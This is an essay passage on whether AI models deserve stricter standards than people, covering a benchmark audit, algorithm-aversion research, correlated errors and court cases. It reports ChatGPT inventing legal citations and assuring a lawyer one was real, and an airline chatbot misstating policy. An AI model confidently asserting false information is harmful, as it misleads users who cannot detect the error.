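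A single test can be both too harsh and too generous. SWE-bench Verified was a popular set of 500 programming problems in which models had to fix faults in real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the marking programs rejected correct solutions, for example because a solution didn't use a specific function name that the problem never mentioned.

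About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a capable programmer who had only the descriptions might have struggled to score much above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a required setting that was not in the problem description.

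Some of the models' failures therefore came from bad marking, and some of their successes probably came from memory. OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too. Someone has to check the questions and the marking, and find out what the models had already seen, because deciding in advance to be generous or strict with models can't correct for these problems.

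### Whether people are harsher on machines

The best-known evidence of a double standard against machines comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In several of their experiments, participants had to predict how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. They could tie their bonus to the predictions of a statistical model or a person. People who had watched the model make predictions, and therefore seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

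Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. This is close to a pure double standard, since the bonus depended only on accuracy and the model was more accurate. But the model was a formula that produced numbers and did not explain its answers in confident prose.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the reverse in other circumstances. People often gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The findings are compatible, because people may trust a machine at first and then turn against it once they see it make a mistake.

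People don't always blame machines more than humans, either. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of accidents in cars controlled jointly by a person and a computer. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. When both had, they blamed the computer less than the human driver.

Experiments with language models suggest that people often fail to notice errors. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's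 own uncertainty.

Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported similar trouble with medical advice in 2025. Three hundred people without medical training rated answers from doctors and a language model. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart, and they rated the model's less accurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

This evidence doesn't support a general claim that people judge machines too harshly. Users may be unfair to a machine after they notice it make a mistake, but they may not notice a fluent chatbot's mistakes at all. The people who call models parrots are also often not the ones who rely on them too much, so one group's scepticism doesn't offset the other's trust.

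### Reasons to ask more of a machine

A person who gives bad advice usually misleads a few people, while a chatbot can mislead millions. But the number of users doesn't by itself justify requiring a lower error rate from chatbots, because the total number of errors would be the same if those users had instead asked human advisers who were wrong just as often.

The stronger reason is that copies of a model tend to make the same errors. Suppose 10,000 people ask each of 100 medical questions. Human advisers get 2% of answers wrong, with their mistakes spread evenly and independently across the questions. A model always gets 99 of the questions right and the other one wrong.

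| | Human advisers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of a million | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers to the worst question | about 200 | 10,000 |
| Error rate if each person asks three advisers, or three copies, and takes the majority answer | about 0.12% | 1% |

The model makes half as many errors as a single human adviser, but second opinions remove most of the human errors and none of the model's. (If each adviser is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that at least two of three independent advisers are wrong is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.0012.) If people normally get a second opinion on serious matters, it would be fair to require the model to be much more accurate than a single human adviser.

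In practice, copies of a model can disagree because they choose their words partly at random, and people often share misconceptions. A developer who finds a model's mistake may also be able to correct it for everyone at once, while retraining 10,000 human advisers would take much longer. The case for a stricter standard therefore depends on how similar the errors are and how quickly somebody finds them.

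Another relevant difference is that a human adviser's hesitation warns the listener that something may be wrong, while a model can write an invented answer as confidently as a correct one. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that this confident style affects how much people believe. But some people are fluent and wrong too, so the standard should depend on how well a source signals its uncertainty. A model that reliably flagged its uncertain answers would have a good claim to more lenient treatment.

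The remaining reason comes from the intent claim that nobody is accountable for what a model produces. A doctor can lose her licence for giving dangerous advice, which gives her a reason to check it, while a model has no licence to lose. But a company can still be liable for a model's output, so this reason is weaker wherever someone is accountable.

### What courts do about human error

Courts have long had to decide how far to trust sincere people with unreliable memories. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), an eyewitness had identified a man from photographs after a killing. The witness had been unsure until investigators encouraged him to choose. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a review of the science of memory, which drew on more than 200 published studies, and concluded that the existing legal test did too little to prevent mistaken identifications.

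Under the rules the court adopted, a defendant who has some evidence that the police influenced a witness can get a hearing before trial. The judge considers how the police ran the identification and circumstances such as the lighting, the witness's stress and the time that had passed. If the risk of a mistake is very high, the judge excludes the identification. Otherwise the jury hears it, with instructions about the factors that can make such evidence unreliable. The court also wanted the police to record how confident a witness was when making the identification, before anyone could say that the witness had picked the right person.

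The court responded to evidence that people misremember by requiring more checks. If we apply the same reasoning to language models, human misremembering is a reason to test both people and models, not to ignore the models' mistakes.

The *Henderson* rules also fit the reasons for caution about models fairly well. They deal with confidence inflated by outside influence, and they make it possible to examine how a statement came about. A witness can take an oath and answer questions in court, and her memory usually affects only one case. A model's error may affect thousands of cases, and asking the model about the error may only produce another confident answer. These differences would make it fair to require more checks on the model.

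This happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in federal court in New York. Lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a document that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The lawyers continued to stand by the decisions after the airline and the court questioned whether they existed. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

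The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but he held that they were responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The same duty would have applied if a junior colleague had invented the cases. This seems fair, because the court could apply one standard to the filing without deciding whether ChatGPT understood what a citation was or whether human lawyers also make mistakes.

The case also shows that someone can be accountable for a model's words even if the model isn't. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The claim that nobody answers for a model's output was false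 in both cases, though it may be true of text that people post online anonymously and without checking it.

None of these verdicts depended on whether the source of the error understood anything. A judge can exclude an eyewitness's identification without doubting that the witness knows what a face is or meant what he said. A hospital could think that a model understood medicine and made as few errors as its doctors, and still refuse to use it because its errors were harder to catch.

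We also hold pocket calculators to a stricter standard than people. We would throw away a calculator that got one sum in a thousand wrong, but we might promote an accountant with the same error rate. The stricter standard is fair because accuracy is the only reason to own a calculator, and we may have no easy way to notice when it fails. It doesn't imply that the accountant understands arithmetic less well than the calculator, or that a calculator with a perfect record understands it at all.
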